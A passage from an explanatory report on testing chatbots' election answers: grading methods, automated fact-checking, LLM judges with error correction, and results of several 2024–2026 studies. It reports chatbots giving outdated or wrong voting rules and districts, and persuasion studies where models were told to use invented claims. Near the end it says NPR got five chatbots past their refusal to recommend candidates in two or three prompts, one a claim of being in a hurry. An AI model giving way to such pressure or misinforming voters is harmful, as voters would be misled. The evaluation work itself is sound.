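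The graders agreed on 96% of the answers, so the kappa of 0.31 doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. But they rarely agreed on which answers were wrong. Of the 15 answers that at least one grader failed, both failed only three. The chatbot's error rate is therefore 1% if both graders must fail an answer for it to count as an error, and 5% if one is enough. When the limit for release is 1% or lower, that difference can decide whether the chatbot is released.

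The tester should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements between graders, and have a third person settle the disputed answers by checking the official source. Second graders should work without seeing the first grader's grades or a model's list of suspected errors, since two people who read the same list may overlook the same error. If there is no time to grade everything twice, the tester can regrade every answer that failed and a random sample of those that passed. The sample is essential because an answer with a wrong deadline that the first grader missed will be among those that passed.

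## Checking large numbers of answers by machine

Testing a chatbot in every state takes thousands of answers, and few organisations can grade that many by hand. Software can check them in hours. A program can compare an answer with a database, search for evidence on each claim, test whether the linked pages support the answer, or ask the chatbot the same question many times to see whether its answer changes. But software makes mistakes, and every method misses some kinds of error.

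The table shows how each method would deal with the four faults in the invented reply to the Marlow County voter.

| Method | Old deadline | Missing witness requirement | Imaginary drop box | Unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a database | Finds it | Finds it if the database lists the required steps | Finds it if the database lists drop boxes | Misses it |
| Search for evidence on each claim | Finds it if the search returns a current page | Misses it | Usually finds it | Misses it |
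| Test of linked pages | Misses it if the linked page is also old | Misses it | Finds it if no linked page mentions the box | Finds it |
| Repeated questions | Misses it if the chatbot gives the same date every time | Misses it if the chatbot always leaves it out | Finds it if the box appears in only some answers | Misses it |

### Comparing answers with a database

Exact comparison works well for facts with a fixed form, such as dates, addresses and names. The tester stores the correct value for each place and election. Software then extracts the value from the chatbot's answer, converts it to a standard format and compares it with the stored value. "Friday, October 23" and "11 days before Election Day" should both become 2026-10-23.

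Most mistakes happen during extraction. If the correct deadline is October 23, a program that looks for that date anywhere in the text would pass an answer that wrongly said the deadline had moved from October 23 to October 29. The program has to extract the date that the answer gives as the current deadline, and a person should check a sample of its extractions.

A program can also compare lists, and should count both wrong and missing names. A program that checked only for wrong names would have passed all of ChatGPT's answers about races for governor in States United's second round, although 88.9% of them left out at least one declared candidate.

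A program can't check a claim that its database doesn't cover. If the database has no entry for drop boxes, the program should record the claim about Eastgate Library as unchecked, not as correct. The tester should report how many claims went unchecked.

### Searching for evidence on each claim

Longer explanations contain many claims that no database covers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used way to score them. They asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic claims, starting from a draft by a language model, and other annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports:

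Score = supported claims / all claims

A system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding cases where it declined. ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, so scores may also be low on questions about minor local races. All three systems also made more errors later in the text, so checking only an answer's opening sentences would make it look more accurate than it is.

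Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, which estimated a system's overall score with an error of under 2%. The overall score can be accurate even when some verdicts on single claims are wrong, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims can cancel out.

An unsupported claim is also not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that 20 either contradicted Wikipedia or were missing from it when it should have mentioned them if they were true. The other ten were subjective or irrelevant statements, annotators' mistakes, and one claim on which Wikipedia was inconsistent.

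Later methods replaced Wikipedia with web search. In SAFE, published in 2024, a language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites vague ones so they make sense alone. "It closes at 8 p.m." might become "The Marlow County clerk's office closes at 8 p.m. on November 3, 2026." The model then drops irrelevant claims, searches the web for each remaining one and decides whether the results support it. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each one. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a newer method called FaStFact searches only for claims the model can't judge confidently on its own, and reads longer passages instead of search snippets. Skipping the search is risky for election rules, because a model can be confident about a deadline that has since changed.

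The tester needs a rule for combining verdicts on individual claims into a verdict on a longer passage. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a rule under which a sentence is contradicted if the evidence contradicts any of its claims, inconclusive if the evidence contradicts none but is inconclusive about at least one, and supported otherwise. Separating "contradicted" from "inconclusive" helps people decide which answers to review first.

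These methods miss omissions if they check only what the answer contains. The Marlow County reply would get full marks for "Sign the return envelope", since the voter does have to sign. Some tests try to measure completeness by setting a target number of supported claims, such as 20. An answer could reach that number with facts about the history of voting by mail and still leave out the witness. A better measure is the share of the answer key's required facts that the answer includes.

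Irrelevant facts can inflate the main score too. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with five techniques meant to make it more accurate and scored the results with VeriScore. Removing true but irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every technique that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source or the model that judged the claims affected the scores more than any of the techniques did. Testers who compare two chatbots, or two versions of one, should therefore keep the whole checking system the same.

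For questions about voting, the tester should also restrict the search to official sites and current pages. An open search may return last year's deadline and make an outdated answer look correct.

### Testing whether a cited page supports the claim

A citation test compares a chatbot's claims with the pages it linked to. A program pairs each claim with its link and saves a copy of the page, and a language model then checks whether the page supports the claim. The test finds invented sources and pages unrelated to the claim. It doesn't establish that the claim is true, because the page may be outdated or may be one of the AI-written voter guides that have misled chatbots.

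*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted, reports on citation tests of AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. At the Times's request, Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, asked Google the same 4,326 questions in October 2025 and February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI.

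According to Oumi, an automated browser entered each question, captured the summary and collected the passages it linked to. One language model judged whether the summary answered the question correctly. Another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported every claim in the summary.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that answered correctly | 85% | 91% |
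| Correct summaries that the sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Summaries both correct and fully supported | About 54% (calculated) | 39% |

Google's answers became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that readers couldn't confirm from the links rose from 37% to 56%. States United misdescribes these figures as error rates. They are percentages of the correct answers only, so a tester can't add them to the percentage of answers that were wrong.

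Links can give false reassurance about a wrong answer. One summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the summary's three links, one led to a Facebook post without the date, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version made by Google differ by no more than about three points. This addresses the complaint about errors but not the one about ordinary searches. The Times also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. At five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. This calculation assumes that every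 search produces an AI summary and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

The figures for unsupported answers also have weaknesses. Oumi compared each summary with the linked passages, not the whole pages, so the pages might contain support that the test missed. A summary failed if even one detail was unsupported, although the sources supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on only 25 accurate summaries, and it has a commercial interest in showing that such detectors are needed. The rise from 37% to 56% is better evidence than either figure alone, because Oumi used the same method both times.

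### Asking the same question repeatedly

A program can look for unreliable answers without comparing them with sources. It asks the same question, say, ten times in separate conversations, extracts the main fact from each answer and groups the answers by meaning. If the groups disagree, a person checks the question. The program should use the chatbot's normal settings, because turning off the randomness in word choice would hide much of the variation.

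One measure of disagreement is semantic entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If seven of ten answers give October 23 as the deadline and three give October 29, H is about 0.88. If all ten agree, H is 0.

But H is also 0 if all ten answers give the old deadline, so a consistently outdated answer passes this test. The chatbot may find the same old page each time, or it may have learned the old rule thoroughly in training. Asking several chatbots doesn't solve the problem, since most of them may repeat the old rule, as most did when de la Fuente and colleagues tested them on Arizona's signature deadline. Repeating a question is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but agreement among the answers is not evidence that they are current.

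### Using one model to grade another

Most of these checks need a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge is easier to check when it answers specific yes-or-no questions instead of giving a mark out of ten. For the Marlow County question, the tester could ask:

- Does the answer give October 23 as the deadline for requesting a ballot?
- Does it say that a witness must sign the envelope?
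- Does it mention a drop box?

The judge also needs the answer key. Without it, the judge may rely on its training and mark an outdated deadline as correct because it learned the same one.

Models tend to favour their own writing, so the judge should come from a different model family than the chatbot. Peters and colleagues tested explanations of party positions using three small models as judges, all from families other than those being tested, and took the majority verdict. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when the judges' mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

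Even a single judge can give different verdicts on the same item when it is run again. Peters and colleagues ran each of their three judges three times on 11,397 items about impartiality. The runs disagreed on 1.3% of verdicts for one judge, 6.3% for another and 9.2% for the third. Much of the disagreement was about whether an answer had softened a party's language, which is harder to decide than whether it contains a date. They did not compare the judges with human graders, so agreement among the judges is the only evidence that the verdicts were right.

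De la Fuente and colleagues did make such a comparison for their leading questions, where a model graded all 600 answers. Analysts reviewed 5% of them, about 30 answers, and put the model's grading accuracy at between 92% and 100%. With so few answers reviewed, the model's true error rate could be nearly 10% even if it graded all 30 correctly. The model also flagged invented figures and factual errors about particular states, but nobody checked whether those flags were right.

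To validate a judge, people grade a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. The tester then calculates the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of right answers it passes. A random sample of 300 answers from a good chatbot may contain too few wrong ones to measure sensitivity. The tester can add known wrong answers from earlier tests or write some, though invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

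### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The share of answers that a judge flags is not the chatbot's error rate. It includes right answers flagged by mistake and leaves out wrong answers that the judge missed:

Flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

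*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee and colleagues count right answers instead of wrong ones, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in their version.

Suppose an automated judge flags 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of correct ones (its specificity). If it flags 15% of all answers, the estimated true error rate is 13.3%. If it flags 6%, the estimate is 1.3%.

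| Per 1,000 answers | 15% flagged | 6% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (estimated) | 133 | 13 |
| Wrong answers the judge flags | 107 | 11 |
| Right answers it flags by mistake | 43 | 49 |
| Wrong answers it misses | 27 | 3 |

When the judge flags 6% of answers, about four in five flags are false alarms. A company that published 6% as its chatbot's error rate would be reporting more than four times the true rate. If the judge flagged 4%, the formula would give a negative error rate, a sign that chance or a wrong estimate of specificity has distorted the result.

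The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because the tester has only estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Leaving out small adjustments that Lee and colleagues make, the 95% margin on each side is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n + t²a(1 − a)/w + (1 − t)²b(1 − b)/r) / (a + b − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n answers, t is the corrected error rate, a is the judge's sensitivity and b is its specificity. To validate the judge, people graded w answers as wrong and r as right. Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers, with w = 50 and r = 200. The margin of error on t is then about 4 percentage points, so the true error rate could be from zero to about 5%.

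Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from specificity. Grading 2,000 right answers instead of 200 would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points, which is still too wide to show that a chatbot meets a limit of 0.5%. With much less work, the tester could grade 598 answers by hand and, if all were right, rule out an error rate of 0.5% or more.

When errors are rare, a judge like this is therefore more useful for finding wrong answers than for estimating how many there are. If people review the 60 answers it flags in every 1,000, they will find about 11 of the 13 wrong ones. As with human grading, they should also review a random sample of the answers that passed.

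A judge may also grade one chatbot's answers more accurately than another's, which makes it harder to compare them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's accuracy as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3. Fiedler found that applying a correction calculated for one model to another could make the less accurate model look better.

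The same can happen with a good judge. Suppose chatbot A is wrong 5% of the time and chatbot B 3%, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, which writes longer answers. The judge flags 12.1% of B's answers. If the tester corrects that rate using the judge's figures for A, B's estimated error rate is 9.5%, almost twice A's. The tester should validate the judge separately for each chatbot and each language before ranking the chatbots.

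### Scoring political claims by the hundred thousand

One of the largest machine checks of political claims was part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to change people's minds on political issues. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted ratings above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that standard.

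Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages to validate the machine's ratings. Their average ratings correlated with the machine's at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. This is good evidence that the machine could tell more accurate messages from less accurate ones, but weaker evidence for the figure of 81%, because a machine that rated every claim 15 points too high could still correlate perfectly with the fact-checkers. Correlation also doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct the figure. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't establish whether the machine rated the other models equally well.

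Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with information, but those messages also contained more false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions that a statistical model identified as most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, up from the usual 6, and 30% were inaccurate, up from 16%.

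Some of this gap could come from the checking method. A model told to supply many facts may use more obscure ones, and the machine may rate a true but obscure statistic as inaccurate because its search finds nothing. The fact-checkers' sample is too narrow to rule this out, although the gap is large and also appeared in GPT-4.5.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasiveness seems to depend on the number of claims, and models that make many claims tend to get more of them wrong. The models were arguing for a side, so the 19% of claims rated inaccurate is not an estimate of how often chatbots err on neutral questions.

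*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar two-step check to newer models and to human persuaders, including champion debaters. Accuracy again varied widely between models. Afterwards, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A company that relies on users to report false political claims is therefore likely to miss many.

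## What tests of election answers have found

Between autumn 2025 and October 2026, at least six groups tested how well chatbots answer questions about US elections. Most chatbots explained general voting rules correctly most of the time. They did worse in Spanish, on rules that had recently changed and on who was running for a particular office. They nearly always rejected well-known conspiracy theories. The headline failure rates ranged from 0% to 90%, mainly because the groups asked different questions and counted different faults.

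### The starting point in 2024

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts met for a workshop run by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group put 26 voter questions to five models and voted on each of the 130 answers (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). An answer counted as inaccurate or harmful if a majority of the experts who graded it said so. By that measure, 51% of the answers were inaccurate and 40% were harmful. GPT-4 did best, with about 20% of its answers inaccurate, compared with nearly half for Claude and more than 60% each for Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

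Many of the errors concerned basic facts. All five models left out that Texas bars voters from wearing a campaign hat at the polls. Four of them gave Nevada registration deadlines weeks before the election and omitted that the state lets people register on the day they vote. When asked about a Philadelphia ZIP code, Gemini replied that no voting precinct with that code existed.

The test was small, so one answer could move a model's score by almost four percentage points. The experts also graded the answers using their own experience and web searches instead of an answer key written beforehand.

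Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the group had used developer interfaces, and Llama 2 was a model for developers. The company said that most of its own chatbot's answers sent people to state election authorities, but this does not show whether the chatbot's other statements were correct. Angwin and colleagues pointed out that developers build apps on these interfaces, so voters may use the models without knowing it. Google also said that its developer interface might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic said its model was not trained often enough to give real-time information about specific elections. In February 2024, after the test, Anthropic announced a trial of a pop-up that sent Claude's users to a voting information site.

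### Registration, deadlines and voting by mail

The lowest error rates come from States United, which tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google Search. In September and October 2025 its researchers collected 497 answers about registration and election dates in six states. About 15 of Google's 216 answers and 23 of ChatGPT's 281 contained a factual error. In January and February 2026 they collected 402 answers to a longer list of questions and found no errors.

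Many of those 402 answers could not have contained an error, because Google had begun replacing its summaries with bare lists of links. States United doesn't say how many answers were lists, but its percentages and link totals fit 160 written answers from ChatGPT, 81 written answers from Google and 161 lists. If so, 40% of the answers made no factual claim, and the finding of zero errors covers only 241 answers. Even if those 241 answers were independent, they would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. Google's written answers alone would rule out only error rates above about 3.6%.

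The improvement is still too large to be luck. If ChatGPT's error rate had stayed at 8.2%, the chance of it giving 160 answers in a row without an error would have been about one in a million. The equivalent chance for Google is about one in 300. These calculations also assume that the answers are independent, and they don't show whether the chatbots got better or the questions got easier.

ChatGPT's written answers were less helpful in directing voters to official sources. ChatGPT couldn't identify the nearest polling place without an address, and 88% of its answers to that question mentioned the state's election site. Only 34% of its other answers did.

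States United asked Google's AI why Google had switched to links. The AI's response was that the change would improve accuracy, reduce hallucinations and make AI search easier to earn money from. States United treats the last reason as an acknowledgment of commercial motives, but the response is weak evidence of what Google intended because a language model isn't a reliable source on its maker's business decisions.

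ISD's June 2026 test was harder because it focused on ten states with changed or disputed rules and also graded answers for completeness. The table shows the share of accurate and complete answers that de la Fuente and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | English | Spanish | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | Below 64% | More than 20 |
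| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | About 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | About 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 64% | 40% | About 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |
| All six | 71% | 55% | 16 |

DeepSeek relied on old information most often. One in five of its English answers was outdated, and 36 answers treated 2025 as the current election cycle.

Results also varied by state. In Georgia, 7% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% in Ohio. One Ohio question asked whether people could still vote if they had moved and missed the deadline to update their address. Seven of the 12 answers were wrong or outdated, often because they sent the voter to the wrong polling place or overstated what would happen to a provisional ballot cast there. (A provisional ballot is one that officials set aside until they have confirmed that the voter is eligible.)

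The spread of scores within a state can help explain why models gave wrong or incomplete answers. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that current information about Arizona was hard for any model to find. The models ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. The best model in each of those two states usually found the right rules, so the others probably could have too. Election officials can help when information is hard to find by removing old pages and making new rules more visible. Fixing models that miss rules other models can find is mainly up to the AI companies.

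In the most recent test, in October 2026, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on the study. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. The study classed 5.9% of answers as wrong in a way that might mislead someone, for example into skipping a required step, turning up on the wrong day or missing a deadline.

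Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The other four products, Perplexity and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews, averaged about 7% if all seven answered the same number of questions. The overall rate of 13.9% therefore describes none of the chatbots well. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving early ones because voters could miss the chance to register.

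Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of their work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers answered that they had separately compared Claude's answers through that interface with its answers on the web and found them similar. Anthropic's objection is plausible because it built official voting information into Claude.ai, which a test through the developer interface might miss. But if the comparison was sound, the interface can't explain much of the one-in-three error rate. Publishing both sets of answers to the same questions would settle the matter. Microsoft did not dispute the result and said it had improved how Copilot responds to questions about elections.

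### The gap between English and Spanish

Every model in ISD's test did worse in Spanish than in English. The average fell by 16 points, about 10 from incomplete answers and the other 6 from outdated or inaccurate ones. Answers in Spanish more often gave the correct main point but left out the deadline, exception or list of accepted documents that people needed to act on it. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave accurate and complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish.

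Literal translation caused part of the gap between the Spanish and English answers, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. Skipped searches may also have contributed. Only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. On ISD's separate set of leading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no linked source, compared with about 3% of English ones. Length does not explain the gap, since the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones.

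De la Fuente and colleagues argue that the gap between English and Spanish is unlikely to close just because models improve, since the models tend to omit information they have. Their results give this mixed support. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in English, had the smallest gap, but Gemini, which came second in English, scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish. A good English score is therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot will answer in Spanish. The gap also varied by state. It was largest in Minnesota, of the ten states tested, where the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish.

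### Candidates and districts

Chatbots are worse at listing the candidates on a ballot than at explaining how to vote. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. News reports have widely repeated this figure, but it appears to come from only 18 answers, 16 of them incomplete. ChatGPT's lists were incomplete less often for attorney general (35.7%) and secretary of state (28.6%). The chatbots relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions and almost never linked to the state's election site.

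The Washington Post ran a much larger test of this kind in autumn 2026, asking six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). It analysed more than 3,000 guides and checked whether each named the right US House district.

The chatbots named no district in 48% of the guides. They named the wrong district in 22% of the rest, or about 11% of all guides.

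| House district in the guide | Share of all guides |
|---|---|
| None named | 48% |
| Correct | About 41% |
| Wrong | About 11% |

Wilkins presented the 48% as a rate of wrong answers, which makes false statements appear more than four times as common as they were. Leaving out a district is a serious gap in a voter guide, but naming the wrong one does more harm because it directs people to candidates they can't vote for. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode did so least often, because they usually named no district.

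These percentages are shares of addresses rather than voters, and a county with a few hundred residents counted as much as Los Angeles County. Most small counties lie within a single House district, while large cities are often split among several, so the average voter may face a higher risk of a wrong answer. Some of the wrong answers may have named outdated districts, since Texas, California and other states adopted new congressional maps in 2025.

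Other errors concerned who was running and for which office. Claude told a voter in Wyoming that Curt Meier and Ana Cordova were competing for a US Senate seat, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the wrong district and then said that its congressman, Steny Hoyer, was facing a challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Most guides included a warning or a link to an official lookup tool, but often put it below hundreds of words of confident and partly wrong information.

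In response, Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works. Those partnerships had not prevented the errors, perhaps because they mainly cover voting procedures, not candidates. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

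### Voter guides written by AI

Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia. It cited My Vote GA, a site that had made the same mistake and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that ChatGPT had used what he called "a small beta site", and corrected the page. Another site, the Ballot Brief, was among the chatbots' most-cited sources. A former executive of the video platform Rumble runs it, largely with AI tools, and says it draws on official government sources.

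A voter who compares several chatbots or opens the link may find the same wrong district each time and take it as confirmation.

ISD found far fewer signs of this problem in June. Government sites made up 60% of the citations in its ordinary answers and civic nonprofits another 25%, and de la Fuente and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had successfully manipulated the models' training data. The difference may come from the questions, because election offices publish pages on voting by mail that chatbots can easily read, while a list of every race at one address is often available only through a lookup form, so unofficial sites can fill the gap. More of these sites may also have appeared as the election approached.

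Choosing official sources does not guarantee a good answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in ISD's test, but 95% of GPT-5.5's citations led to government sites, compared with 38% of Gemini's.

### Conspiracy theories and leading questions

Chatbots have done best at resisting false claims about election fraud. When ISD asked models leading questions containing false or misleading claims, they refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and 89% of their Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the remaining answers were ambiguous. Meta's Muse Spark hedged in 22% of its English answers and Gemini in 18%, while no other model exceeded 4%.

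Some hedging may be justified. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The state ordered a new congressional election after a political operative ran an illegal absentee-ballot scheme in 2018, so a flat denial that such fraud happens would also be wrong.

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, pressed the chatbots harder by posing as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about elections and repeatedly questioning the replies. Every chatbot disputed every theory, often while praising the user's concern for the country. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that he had expected the chatbots to give in because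 they tend to agree with their users. He thinks the praise makes the correction more persuasive.

The details were much less reliable. About a third of the answers contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Half had at least one of these problems, so about one in six must have had both. For example, a chatbot could correctly deny that voting machines had switched votes but support this with a wrong figure. A suspicious reader who notices the mistake may dismiss the whole answer.

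According to Norden, many of the bad links led to pages of the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and a lot of these no longer worked because the Trump administration had taken them down. Users can't check a chatbot's claim whether the linked page was removed or made up, but testers should record the two separately.

The chatbots also failed when the researchers showed them fake evidence. Norden told Hendrix that they were "uniformly bad" at recognising AI-generated images. The chatbots sometimes described pictures they had made as real photographs. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026), who also worked on the study, reports the same weakness with audio and video. The center contacted the major AI companies on the day it published its findings, and Norden said that all those that had replied by mid-August were willing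 to talk.

The theories in these tests were mostly old ones that journalists and officials have debunked many times. Chatbots could already handle the most famous of them in 2024. In the AI Democracy Projects' test, all five models satisfied every reviewer on only one question, which was about evidence that the 2020 election had been stolen. These results don't show how chatbots would treat a new rumour about one county on election night, when few reliable pages about it exist. Norden is fairly hopeful, because new rumours tend to repeat familiar themes. De la Fuente and colleagues are more cautious, because the models they tested did better on specific past fraud claims than on vaguer ones that are harder to disprove.

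NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and Bot Mutiny reports that all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to NPR's invented liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought this response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that such requests appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations in a September sample. These replies are about how common the behaviour is, and do not contradict NPR's finding that the refusals were easy to get around.

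### Why the headline figures differ

The highest failure rate comes from Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of their answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. Forum AI therefore failed more than half of the election answers without finding a factual error in them. A headline in anchorchange, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, nevertheless called the tools "wrong 90% of the time".

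According to The Star, Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with input from experts, although anchorchange describes them as "expert-judged". The 36% is therefore the share of answers that the model flagged, not an error rate corrected for the model's own mistakes. Grok's share was the highest, at nearly 52%. If all four chatbots answered the same questions, the other three averaged about 31%. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other companies did not comment.

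| Test | When | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | January 2024 | Voters' questions, chosen by experts | Most graders called the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates | Factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Voting procedures and candidates | Factual error | 0% |
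| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Election news | Error, bias or poor source | 90% |
| | | | Factual error only | 36% |
| ISD, in English | June 2026 | Procedures in ten difficult states | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| | | | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Brennan Center | February–August 2026 | Conspiracy theories | Factual error | About 33% |
| | | | Factual error or bad citation | 50% |
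| Washington Post | Published October 2026 | House district for an address | Wrong district | About 11% |
| | | | Wrong district or none | About 59% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| | | | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The definition of a failure has the clearest effect, because the same answers can produce different failure rates. The rate for the Post's guides could be 11%, 22% or 59%, depending on whether a missing district counts as a failure and which guides the denominator includes.

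Results also depend heavily on how hard the questions are. States United asked for the date of the general election, which is the same in every state and appears on many web pages. ISD asked about exceptions that even careful voters may not know. A chatbot could easily answer every question of the first kind correctly and still get a quarter of the second kind wrong.

The effect of the interface is harder to judge. ISD and the AI Democracy Projects mostly or entirely used developer interfaces, and Dewey Square Group used one for part of its work. States United used the public products and found the fewest errors, but it asked some of the easiest questions, so its low error rate can't be attributed to the interface.

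The date of a test can raise or lower a chatbot's measured accuracy. Companies add official data before an election, but candidates also withdraw, courts change rules and unofficial voter guides multiply. OpenAI announced on October 20 that its voting information from Democracy Works was live across the United States, which was too late for ISD's test and possibly partway through the October study. Testing can also lead companies to change their chatbots. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to alter how theirs handled requests for voter guides after the Post contacted them, so the same test a week later might have produced different results.

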